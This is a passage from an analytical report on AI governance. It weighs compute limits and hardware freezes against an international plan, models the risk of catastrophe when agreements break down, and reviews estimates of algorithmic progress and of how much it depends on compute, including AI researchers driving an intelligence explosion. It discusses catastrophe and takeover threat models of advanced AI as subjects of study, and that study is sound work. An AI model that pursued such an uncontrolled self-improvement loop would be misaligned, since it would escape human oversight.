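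Abundant lawful compute makes a secret project relatively weaker but gives it more compute to seize if it succeeds. The AI Futures Project has modeled both secret projects and AI progress but still doesn't consider the answer obvious, and says that dismantling the supply chain could plausibly be as good as Plan A or better. A milder freeze that leaves existing chips in use falls between the two, because lawful developers would keep a large lead over a secret project without adding to the compute it could seize.

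### How the choice depends on the default risk

Forethought says its critique should matter less to people who are very pessimistic. If an intelligence explosion is 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, making it 100 times faster can't make extinction much more likely. The risk could rise much further for someone who puts it at 10 percent by default. That person may expect no software intelligence explosion because researchers would run short of compute for experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model. Plan A would supply the missing compute, and if the plan then broke down, it could cause an explosion that would not otherwise have happened.

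A small calculation makes the difference clearer. Let b be the chance that the agreement breaks down, q the risk of catastrophe if it holds, and p the risk after a breakdown. The total risk is

R = (1 − b) × q + b × p

Suppose q is 5 percent. A pessimist who expects a 99 percent risk without the plan, and near-certain catastrophe after a breakdown, should prefer Plan A to doing nothing unless a breakdown is almost certain. For an optimist who expects a 10 percent risk without the plan, and 50 percent after a breakdown with all the extra chips, the plan lowers total risk only if b is below about 11 percent. If a hardware freeze kept the risk after a breakdown at 10 percent, the freeze would lower the optimist's total risk for any b below 100 percent. These inputs are illustrative, and q might be higher under a freeze because developers would have less readable models.

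The extra chips still matter to the pessimist because they may make a breakdown more likely, whereas Forethought's reasoning about the 99 percent case covers only how bad a breakdown would be. If the extra chips raised b, the chance of a breakdown, from 20 to 40 percent, the pessimist's total risk would rise from 24 to 43 percent. Someone who expects disaster by default should therefore choose mainly by which approach is more likely to hold and to produce aligned AI, while someone who expects things to go fairly well should put more weight on how bad a failure would be.

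People who don't expect superintelligence soon have little reason to want either approach. thezvi, who thinks it is probably coming soon, accepts that anyone who disagrees should oppose Plan A and say so plainly.

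## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Most of the calculations so far assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. That figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models released up to 2023. Most later estimates based on published models are higher, and one is a factor of 60 each year. At that rate, a fixed limit on compute would lose its effect much sooner.

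### Two ways to measure the fall

One method is to pick a level of capability and track the least compute anyone has needed to reach it each year. AlexNet was the best image classifier of 2012. By 2019, researchers could match it with a forty-fourth of the training compute, according to a result cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year over those seven years.

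This method is weak because few models sit at any given level, so one odd pair can ruin the estimate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) warn of this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, each year.

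Their own main method is statistical. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability, then related each model's position on that scale, C, to its training compute, F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Like Whitfill and colleagues, they found k within families of models trained with one recipe in several sizes, in this case three families from Meta. With k known, they could work out b for every other model and see how fast it rose. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of

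exp(Δb / k)

With their averages, Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, this comes to about 6x a year.

The statistical method uses models at every level of performance, so nobody has to choose a threshold. But it needs a lot of good data, and as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out, it assumes a particular mathematical relation between compute and performance that is unlikely to be exactly right.

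### The main estimates

The 2024 study fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It covered pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, in which developers refine the model for particular uses. Its central estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability fell 3x a year. A later recalculation with updated data gave the same estimate but a wider 95 percent interval, from 1.5x to 64x.

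Ho and colleagues' estimate of 6x a year is also uncertain. The three Meta families give 5x, 4x and 20x when used separately, and the full range is 1x to 50x. They also used the simpler method of sorting models into narrow bands of capability and tracking the least compute in each. Estimates from the bands ranged from 2x to 400x a year, with a median near 10x.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies nearly the same method to models released between 2023 and 2025, using an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median fall in compute across levels of capability is 16x a year. A weighted average gives about 60x, but this depends heavily on a single level, where the compute needed apparently fell 30,000-fold a year. Without that level, the weighted average is about 25x. The paper's overall estimate is 20x, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to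 200x.

Epoch AI reviewed these studies in 2026 and offered a best guess of 10x a year, including post-training.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical, pre-training only | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Statistical | 3.5x | 2x to 37x |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical, slope from model families | 6x | 1x to 50x |
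| Ho and colleagues | Simple regression on compute and date | 20x | 7x to 40x |
| Ho and colleagues | Least compute at fixed capability | 10x | 2x to 400x |
| MIRI | Least compute at fixed capability | 16x or 60x | 2x to 200x (overall judgement) |
| Epoch AI | Judgement based on the literature | 10x | 2x to 50x |

The studies share much of their data, so the agreement in this table is weaker evidence than it looks. The ranges also mean different things, since some are statistical intervals, some are the spread between families or bands, and the last two are personal judgements.

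### Why the estimates differ

Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so researchers have to work with few models and rough guesses. Ho and colleagues' main estimate takes its slope, k, from only 12 models, and the result depends heavily on k. If b rises by 0.3 a year and k is 0.12, as in the Llama 3.1 family, the compute needed falls 12x a year. If k is instead 0.22, the value they get by fitting one line through all models with known compute, it falls only 3.9x. This is because when capability responds less to compute, more of the observed improvement has to come from something else.

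Errors in the compute figures can also make the simpler method's estimate too high. The method selects the model that used the least compute, so it is likely to select one whose listed compute is too low. An early version of MIRI's analysis gave a rate of about 200x a year, largely because the database had the wrong compute for a couple of models.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a deeper problem with the 2024 study, which assumed that all developers are equally efficient at any given date. Suppose one developer uses good algorithms and a small dataset, while another uses poor algorithms and a large dataset, and their models turn out equally good. An analyst who assumes they used the same algorithms will conclude that extra data barely helps. Since models improved over the years as datasets grew, the analyst must then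 attribute that improvement to the passage of time, which this method counts as algorithmic progress.

The 2024 study may have underestimated how much additional data reduces a model's error. In controlled experiments, doubling the data cut the part of the error that comes from limited data by about 23 percent (an exponent of 0.37). The 2024 study's exponent was about 0.04, which implies a cut of only 3 percent. The estimated exponential growth rate of efficiency is inversely proportional to this exponent, so it could be about nine times too high. Dividing that rate by nine would reduce growth from 3x a year to about 1.13x.

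Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if the developers with the best algorithms tend to have the largest datasets. In a simulation with a true rate of 45 percent a year, the method gave either 16.5 or 93 percent, depending on the direction of the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size. One of the 2024 study's researchers accepts in Epoch AI's review that the objection is potentially devastating.

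Ho and colleagues avoid most of this problem by measuring k within model families, where the algorithms do not vary, but their result therefore depends on a dozen models from one company.

Studies can underestimate or overestimate how fast the compute needed falls, depending on how they treat post-training. The 2024 study leaves it out, so it misses some of the largest recent gains. Early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with about ten times the compute. Newer studies include such gains but mostly omit the compute used to produce them, because developers do not disclose it. This makes models look more efficient than they are. MIRI estimates that post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models it analysed, though Grok 4 is a known exception. If that is right, the error is small for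 most models.

Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* checks its trend against two models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3 came out seven and a half months later and did better with about a tenth of the training compute, a reduction of roughly 40x a year. But it writes so much more per answer that it costs more to run despite being smaller, which offsets part of the saving in training.

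Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress, since developers may tune models to do well on a test without making them better at much else. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks whose results leading developers publicise with benchmarks whose results they don't. The result is mildly reassuring, because models scored 0.12 units of capability higher on the publicised ones, which is less than three months' progress at the frontier, and the difference was not statistically significant. MIRI's index has a related problem. It includes tasks such as using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023, so it understates how good older models were at the work their developers cared about.

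### Better data and distillation

All these studies count better training data as algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for most of that progress. Developers used to train on raw web pages. Now they filter those pages heavily, pay experts to write new material and have existing models generate more. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, including successful reinforcement learning and new designs for the attention mechanism.

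Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared how much better data and better training recipes reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. They took one published recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of them at equal compute budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The newest, UltraFineWeb, came from a much larger scrape of the web, filtered by a classifier trained to identify text that improves a model. At the largest budget, six years of improvements in data cut the compute needed 12-fold, while improvements in recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

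Multiplying the separate savings from the recipe and the dataset would give 44-fold, but the newest recipe and dataset together saved only about 15-fold over the oldest pair, or 1.57x a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports a similar shortfall for changes to the algorithm alone: improvements whose separate gains multiply to 21.7x gave 7.9x when combined. So multiplying separate gains, such as 3x from pre-training and 3x from post-training, is a risky way to estimate total progress.

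Patel and Han's 1.57x is well below the estimates from published models, but it is a narrower measure that excludes post-training, data written by experts and data generated by other models. The test questions were fairly easy and mostly multiple choice, and some improvements help only in larger runs. On the other hand, careful filtering may matter less for a large model, which can learn from mediocre text as well. In an earlier comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

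*On the Origin*'s revised estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 2.1 a year from 2012 to 2023. The estimate extrapolates from small experiments, borrows some figures from other work, and leaves out most gains from data.

The cost of matching an old model today gives another check. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. A recent open project, nanochat, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that the saving could come from cheaper hardware (6x), better learning algorithms (5x), fitting the software to the chips (2.5x) and better data (8x). On that split, the gains other than hardware come to 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9x a year. The split is a guess by someone who admits to having no experience of training language models, but the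 600-fold total does not depend on it.

The same essay warns that similar figures can measure different things. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4x a year. His figure is similar to the 2024 study's but may not support it, because he appears to include engineering that keeps chips busy as clusters grow. If a company buys more chips, finds that they spend more time idle, and then fixes the problem, it may count the fix as algorithmic progress and also count all the new chips as growth in compute.

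When a small model is distilled from a larger one, researchers usually count only the small model's training compute, so the saving looks like a better algorithm. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main estimate. Including them lowered the estimate only slightly, from 6x to 5x, but companies often do not say whether they used distillation, so the main estimate probably still included some distilled models.

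The source of the gains matters for a compute limit because rules against research on new training methods would not stop developers from collecting or generating better data. The gains from filtering are limited, since most of the datasets Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and nobody can keep improving the selection forever. It is still unclear how far generated data can make up for that.

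### Frontier progress and catch-up

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing two rates. The catch-up rate is how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. The frontier rate is how fast the leading developer gets more out of its own compute, which determines how fast it could keep advancing if its training runs stopped growing.

Followers can distil the leader's model and copy its published methods, and they already know that the capability is possible. MIRI's analysis is meant to measure catch-up, so it includes distilled models. The rate also depends on which model followers are trying to match. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the *Rosetta Stone* study, objected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 had used unusually large amounts of compute for their capabilities, which made it easy for others to match them with much less. When MIRI's analyst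 left both out, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x, while the median stayed at 16x. Shah withdrew the claim that these models drove the result, though he still considered the method unreliable. He agreed that 3x is too low for catch-up.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The MIRI analyst then predicted that a year later someone would have matched it with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold fall. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³, about a 13-fold fall. The forecasts came due on 29 September 2026. Artificial Analysis announced version 4.3 of its index, which both had used, that same month, so settling the forecasts would require scores on the 2025 version.

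Progress from better algorithms is harder to measure at the frontier because nobody in 2023 trained a model with 2026's compute, so there is no comparable older model to set against today's leading ones. In the closest available estimate, Ho and colleagues find that with training compute held fixed, better algorithms and data would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5. The frontier has been rising by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A leading developer whose training compute stopped growing would therefore keep improving at a little over half its previous pace, provided that its research was unaffected. That could be too high, because some of the models behind the estimate may have learned from larger ones, which a developer with capped compute could not count on having.

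This is the rate that matters for a cap on the leader. It also determines when a legal training run could first produce a dangerous model, if governments impose the cap before anyone has built such a model to distil. The catch-up rate matters for how soon small groups can reach a capability after someone else has. Barnett's range of 3x to 60x a year, used earlier to work out how long a limit would last, mixes the two rates. Its fast end comes from catch-up, so it probably overstates how quickly a cap on everyone would lose its effect.

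The recent evidence on catch-up fits a rate of roughly 10x to 20x a year better than 3x. The frontier rate could well be lower, but the evidence doesn't establish that. If extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, a better algorithm could substitute for a very large amount of compute. Epoch AI also notes that the best models improved over the year before its review without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if the frontier rate is close to the 1.6x to 2.1x a year found in the small experiments.

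### What would narrow the range

Developers could improve these estimates by disclosing how much compute they used. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level first, and perhaps with less compute, but MIRI's analysis left it out because nobody outside the company had a reliable figure. If o1 used less, the steepest line in the data would be less steep. Regulators that already use training-compute thresholds could ask for these figures and publish them after a delay.

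Disclosure would also have to cover post-training, including how much compute it used and how much of the training data came from larger models. Without knowing how much data came from larger models, researchers cannot tell whether a model improved because of a better training method or because it learned from a larger model's output. The only yearly estimate for post-training alone in Epoch AI's review is 3x, which Anthropic gave informally and without explanation.

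Even if developers disclosed everything, the bias Whitfill describes would remain, because developers choose how much compute to use partly according to how good their algorithms are. An experiment avoids this bias because the researcher decides how much compute each recipe gets. Ho and Whitfill have since called for better experimental evidence in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

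Patel and Han's grid of seven recipes and seven datasets is a good model for such an experiment, but they used about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for each combination. Repeating it at 10²² FLOP would take at least 784 H100s for a week, based on the earlier figure of 16 H100s per run. Few universities could afford that, but a leading developer could do it with a small fraction of its chips and could include its own unpublished recipes.

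## How far algorithmic progress depends on compute

A compute limit could slow algorithmic progress in two ways. Researchers with fewer chips might find fewer improvements, and developers limited to smaller training runs might gain less from the improvements they already have. An improvement can take far more compute to benefit from than to find. Google's researchers found the Transformer with very little compute, but most of its benefit came later, in training runs more than a million times larger.

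### Gains that grow with the training run

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They replaced modern components of a tiny Transformer (3.6 million parameters) with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes made little difference. A newer formula for each artificial neuron's output improved efficiency by 1.17x, a better way of encoding word positions by 1.44x, and new schedules for the size of each training adjustment by less than 1.05x.

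Replacing four newer components with older ones at the same time, to approximate the 2017 Transformer, increased the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33, although the gains measured separately multiply to 3.43. Gundlach and colleagues compare swapping one component at a time to fitting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in a Model T, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributes by itself.

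The missing gains turned up when they varied the size of the training run. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same web text and measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶. For both designs, loss fell along a smooth curve:

loss − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

C is training compute, a is a constant, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match the Transformer's loss, the LSTM needs compute proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its compute. The 2017-style Transformer has an exponent of 0.089, close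 to the modern one, so the changes since then gave roughly the same gain at every size tested.

Gundlach and colleagues identify one other improvement that depends strongly on scale, a change in how developers divide compute between a bigger network and more data. Under 2020 guidance named after the researcher Jared Kaplan, a developer with 100 times as much compute should make the network about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much data. Under later guidance, named after the model Chinchilla, the developer should increase both about tenfold. The two approaches perform almost equally well in mid-sized runs, but by the paper's calculation, switching to the Chinchilla guidance reduces the compute needed for the largest run it considers by nearly a factor of 10.

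That run is 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which the paper takes as typical of a leading model in 2025, although the largest runs were far bigger. At that size, all the improvements together give a 21,400x gain over an LSTM. Switching to the Transformer contributes 846x, and the Chinchilla correction contributes most of another factor of ten. Together, these two changes account for 91 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The paper's original total for 2012 to 2023 was 6,930x, or 2.23x a year, and the revised total is 3,360x.

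A yearly rate of algorithmic progress can therefore depend on the baseline and on how fast training runs grow. Suppose developers adopt one good design and then only train it in larger and larger runs. Their algorithms would appear to improve by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but not compared with ordinary Transformers. Some of the progress that researchers have attributed to new discoveries therefore came from growth in compute, and that part would stop if the size of training runs were capped.

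Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms estimate that holding training runs at 10¹⁸ FLOP would reduce the algorithmic gain from 2017 to 2025 from 21,400-fold to 155-fold, or from 3.5x to 1.9x per year. Nearly all of the 155x still comes from switching to the Transformer. The other changes in the calculation amount to only about 2.7x over the eight years.

If this pattern continues, better algorithms would weaken a cap on training runs more slowly than the usual figures imply. If algorithms improved 1.9x a year, a thousandfold margin would last about 11 years, compared with 6.3 years at 3x. But the pattern also makes it harder to do what Plan A proposes, which is to hold back algorithms while compute grows. The advantage of a scale-dependent method increases with the size of the run, so researchers would find it hard to miss. In Forethought's example, if the Transformer had never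 been discovered, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by perhaps 100x.

A temporary cap also becomes riskier. In the earlier example, a three-year cap ends and developers can suddenly use 64 times as much compute. If someone had found a method during the cap that scaled as well as the Transformer, its advantage over the older method would grow another fivefold in the first large run.

### Why the extrapolation could be wrong

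The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the Transformer runs less than 10¹⁸, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extend their curves by at least five orders of magnitude. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, chips that Nvidia launched in 2017.

Small errors change the estimate a great deal over that distance. The revised paper varies the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total for 2023 ranges from 485x to 35,860x, or from about 1.75x to 2.6x a year. If the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP can also vary, the range is 17x to more than 2,000,000x.

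Better tuning could also narrow the gap between LSTMs and Transformers, and might let LSTMs keep up for longer. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs. They also long believed that stochastic gradient descent, an older training method, was far worse for Transformers than the newer Adam, but careful tuning removed much of the difference.

The error could equally be in the other direction. The paper assigns a flat 2x gain to mixture-of-experts designs, which divide a network into parts and use only some of them for each piece of text. Forethought points to two studies in which this gain grows with compute, reaching 7x at 10²² FLOP in one and 20x at 10²⁰ in the other. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* also observes that much research on models has made very large runs possible by stopping them from becoming unstable or running out of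 memory. Comparing efficiency in small runs captures little or none of that benefit.

Gundlach and colleagues did not test data or post-training, the two areas where developers have probably made the most progress recently. The gains from data filtering may instead shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering helps small training runs but that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter. If so, a cap on training compute would largely preserve the gains from filtering.

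Reinforcement learning probably needs scale, because a model can learn from its successes only if it sometimes succeeds. Beren Millidge thinks the method began to work for language models partly because the underlying models had become good enough to earn some reward on their own. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues (2025) in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves. According to Forethought, no study gives clean figures for how much compute such methods save at each scale, like those Gundlach and colleagues give for pre-training. The most detailed numbers on scale dependence therefore cover pre-training, which now matters less to frontier progress.

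### What it takes to find an improvement

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much compute it takes to discover algorithmic improvements. He listed 36 improvements to pre-training used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each one, he used the original publication to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

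The table lists five of them and how long the same operations would take on 16 H100s, the largest cluster the MIRI draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

| Improvement | Purpose | FLOP in the original experiments | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into word fragments | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 9 minutes |
| Transformer | Compares words directly | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 40 minutes |
| RMSNorm | Keeps a network's internal numbers in range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 2 hours |
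| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 10 hours |
| ZeRO | Spreads training over many chips | Negligible | Needed about 50 H100s' worth of hardware |

A quarter of the 36 improvements took almost no compute to develop. FlashAttention and several others carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers don't need to train a whole model to know the result will be right. They may still need many chips at once to check that the method works on a large cluster.

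Barnett then asked how many of the improvements researchers could have developed under various caps. About half would have been possible if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half under a cap of eight H100s' worth of hardware. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight.

Losing half of all improvements would still slow progress substantially, from 3x a year to about 1.7x if they all contributed equally. But they contribute very unequally, and neither cap would have prevented the most valuable one by far, the Transformer.

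The counts also leave out much of the compute used in research, because published experiments exclude failed ideas, preliminary work and later tests in large models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." For example, later researchers traced the error in the 2020 advice on data partly to experiments on models that were too small. But researchers under a cap would abandon weak ideas sooner and look for methods that take little compute to test. Barnett's figures therefore measure how much compute researchers used when it was plentiful, which may be well above or below what a discovery requires.

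The compute used to develop algorithmic improvements is also rising. Excluding improvements that used negligible compute, operations per published improvement grew 2.53x a year and hardware capacity grew 2.14x, while hardware performance per dollar improved only about 1.3x. If these trends continue, the median improvement in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Compute caps that would not have affected most past discoveries might then slow new ones. Researchers may not need this much compute, though, since people with more chips tend to use them.

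In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) is more optimistic about what compute limits could do. He and colleagues at the University of Chicago divided improvements into compute-independent ones, which already help small models, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or not at all until models are large. On a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, three compute-independent improvements together gave a 3.5x gain. Some of that gain is probably saved time rather than saved computation, since FlashAttention, one of the three, does not reduce the number of operations. For compute-dependent improvements, they found reported gains of 10x to 50x, and Josephson estimates that these account for perhaps 99 percent of the total.

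One of Josephson's examples is multi-query attention, which saves memory. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, so its value became clear only as models grew. He infers that restricting hardware would slow the discovery of the most important methods.

His evidence supports part of this. The group tested only one size of model and sorted improvements partly by whether they appeared in large models, so the experiment did not measure how gains grow with scale. The classification also assumes that if a method helps in large runs, researchers need large runs to find it. This looks wrong for the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues measured a sixfold advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and by Barnett's count its inventors used less than a millionth of the compute in today's largest runs. Multi-query attention is a better example of a method whose value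 researchers could easily overlook without large models.

### The same question with AI researchers

If AI systems take over AI research, the supply of researchers could grow enormously while the number of chips stays fixed. Whether that causes a software intelligence explosion depends largely on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe such cases with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

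Y = (½X^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of research relative to today, X is experiment compute and L is research labour, human or artificial. All three start at 1, and the weights are equal only for convenience. The number ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are complements if σ is below 1, so that a shortage of either limits research, and substitutes if σ is above 1.

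Suppose a company gets 100 times as much research labour with the same chips. If ρ is −1, research becomes 1.98 times as fast, and even unlimited labour could at most double its original speed. If ρ is 0.61, research becomes 35 times as fast, and adding more labour could keep increasing its speed without limit.

| ρ | σ | Speed with 100 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
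| −1 | 0.50 | 2x | 2x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9x | 5.7x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6x | 32x |
| 0 | 1 | 10x | no ceiling |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 35x | no ceiling |

Whitfill and Wu put this function into a model of algorithmic progress in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then find better algorithms. As before, λ measures how much extra research effort helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If compute and labour are substitutes, the loop accelerates without limit when λ is greater than β. If they are complements, chips eventually cap research effort, and the loop can accelerate without limit only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

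The estimate of σ uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the period, and the companies shifted heavily towards it. This gives σ = 2.58, which means that compute and staff substitute easily for each other.

The second version of the model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments close to the size of the company's largest training runs. Chips got cheaper, but the largest runs grew so much that each such experiment became more expensive. This version gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

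Neither result deserves much weight. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most of them. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Because the method relies on changes, using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio were constant, but it has probably changed. The assumption is especially damaging to the second version, where training compute determines the quantity being explained and is also one of the explanatory variables, so the excellent fit (an R-squared of 0.982) is largely automatic.

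A few months earlier, Tom Davidson of Forethought had replied to Epoch AI's version of the compute objection, which used an estimate for American manufacturing (σ = 0.7). Davidson argues that such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. The estimates imply that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold. He considers any ceiling below 10x implausible, because such researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failures early. His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case a shortage of compute would hardly matter at first but would slow the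 later stages.

He also answers the argument, which Whitfill and Wu later built into their second version, that algorithmic progress requires near-frontier experiments. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of these experiments that the supply can support has fallen over the past decade. If they were essential to algorithmic progress, it should have slowed, and it has not. Josephson replies that experiments at leading companies are small only compared with the largest training runs, since they may use hundreds of H100s.

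Davidson's argument has another difficulty. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the apparently steady progress came from using a few old discoveries in larger runs, so researchers' rate of discovery could have fallen without showing up in the usual estimates.

Epoch AI points out that models of an intelligence explosion generally don't treat larger training runs as a source of measured algorithmic progress, though they may include the compute for experiments. They therefore probably give researchers too much credit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explicitly sets aside both training and experiment compute as bottlenecks and models only how AI labour replaces human labour. Progress from better data might avoid the training bottleneck, for example if AI systems built better practice tasks for other models. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent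 an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow such an explosion but not stop it.

The two sides' forecasts are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute grows by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware. Epoch AI's reviewer, who expects strong bottlenecks, gives about a 15 percent chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

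### Recent progress without much larger training runs

As mentioned earlier, models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which would be hard to explain if better algorithms helped only in larger runs. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely cause. DeepSeek-V3 had already shown how much a developer can do with limited hardware. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on faster chips.

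This is evidence against the idea that algorithmic progress stops as soon as training runs stop growing. It is weaker evidence about a freeze on all chips, because developers kept adding compute for experiments, data generation and inference. Training compute may also have grown more than outsiders can see, through undisclosed post-training. A slowdown could also come later. Redwood Research guesses in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years after compute growth does. DeepSeek still used a large cluster, and Josephson notes that its most valuable methods work best at scale.

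The evidence fits partial dependence on compute better than full dependence or none. A cap on the size of training runs would probably reduce the gains from scale-dependent improvements but leave most of the search for new ones unaffected. A freeze on all chips would slow the search too, but Barnett's examples of discoveries that needed little compute suggest that the slowdown would be smaller than in models where experiment compute is the only input to research.

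### Experiments that could settle the question

Researchers could test the largest extrapolation with little compute. The fitted curves predict that an LSTM needs about 220 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about a day and a half on 16 H100s, though it would take longer in practice because LSTMs use chips inefficiently. If the true advantage were 50x, most of the claimed gain at the frontier would disappear. Researchers should then run the same test on datasets and reinforcement learning, tuning each method separately at every size.

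Measuring how much discovery depends on compute would take a different experiment. A laboratory could give similar teams of AI research agents the same starting recipe and deadline, and vary agent labour and experiment compute independently. It would then train each team's best recipe at large scale and compare the results, since some improvements found in small experiments would fail in larger runs. If ten times the labour with the same experiment compute produced little more progress, compute would be a severe bottleneck. For that tenfold increase in labour, the CES function predicts a speed-up of 1.8x if ρ is −1 and 4.6x if ρ is 0.61.

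A few weeks of this would measure substitution much more directly than 27 observations of company spending. It would not show how quickly ideas run out over several years, or whether researchers who expected a permanent shortage would eventually learn to work with far fewer chips.

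## When delay lowers total risk and when it only moves it

A compute limit can slow AI by years and still leave the chance of catastrophe unchanged. Delay reduces risk only if people learn something useful in the extra time and the benefit outweighs the danger of waiting.

### State hazard and step hazard

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state hazard from step hazard. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in the world. It grows with each month the system is in use, because the system has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows. Delaying the step by a year leaves this hazard unchanged unless someone makes the step safer in the meantime.

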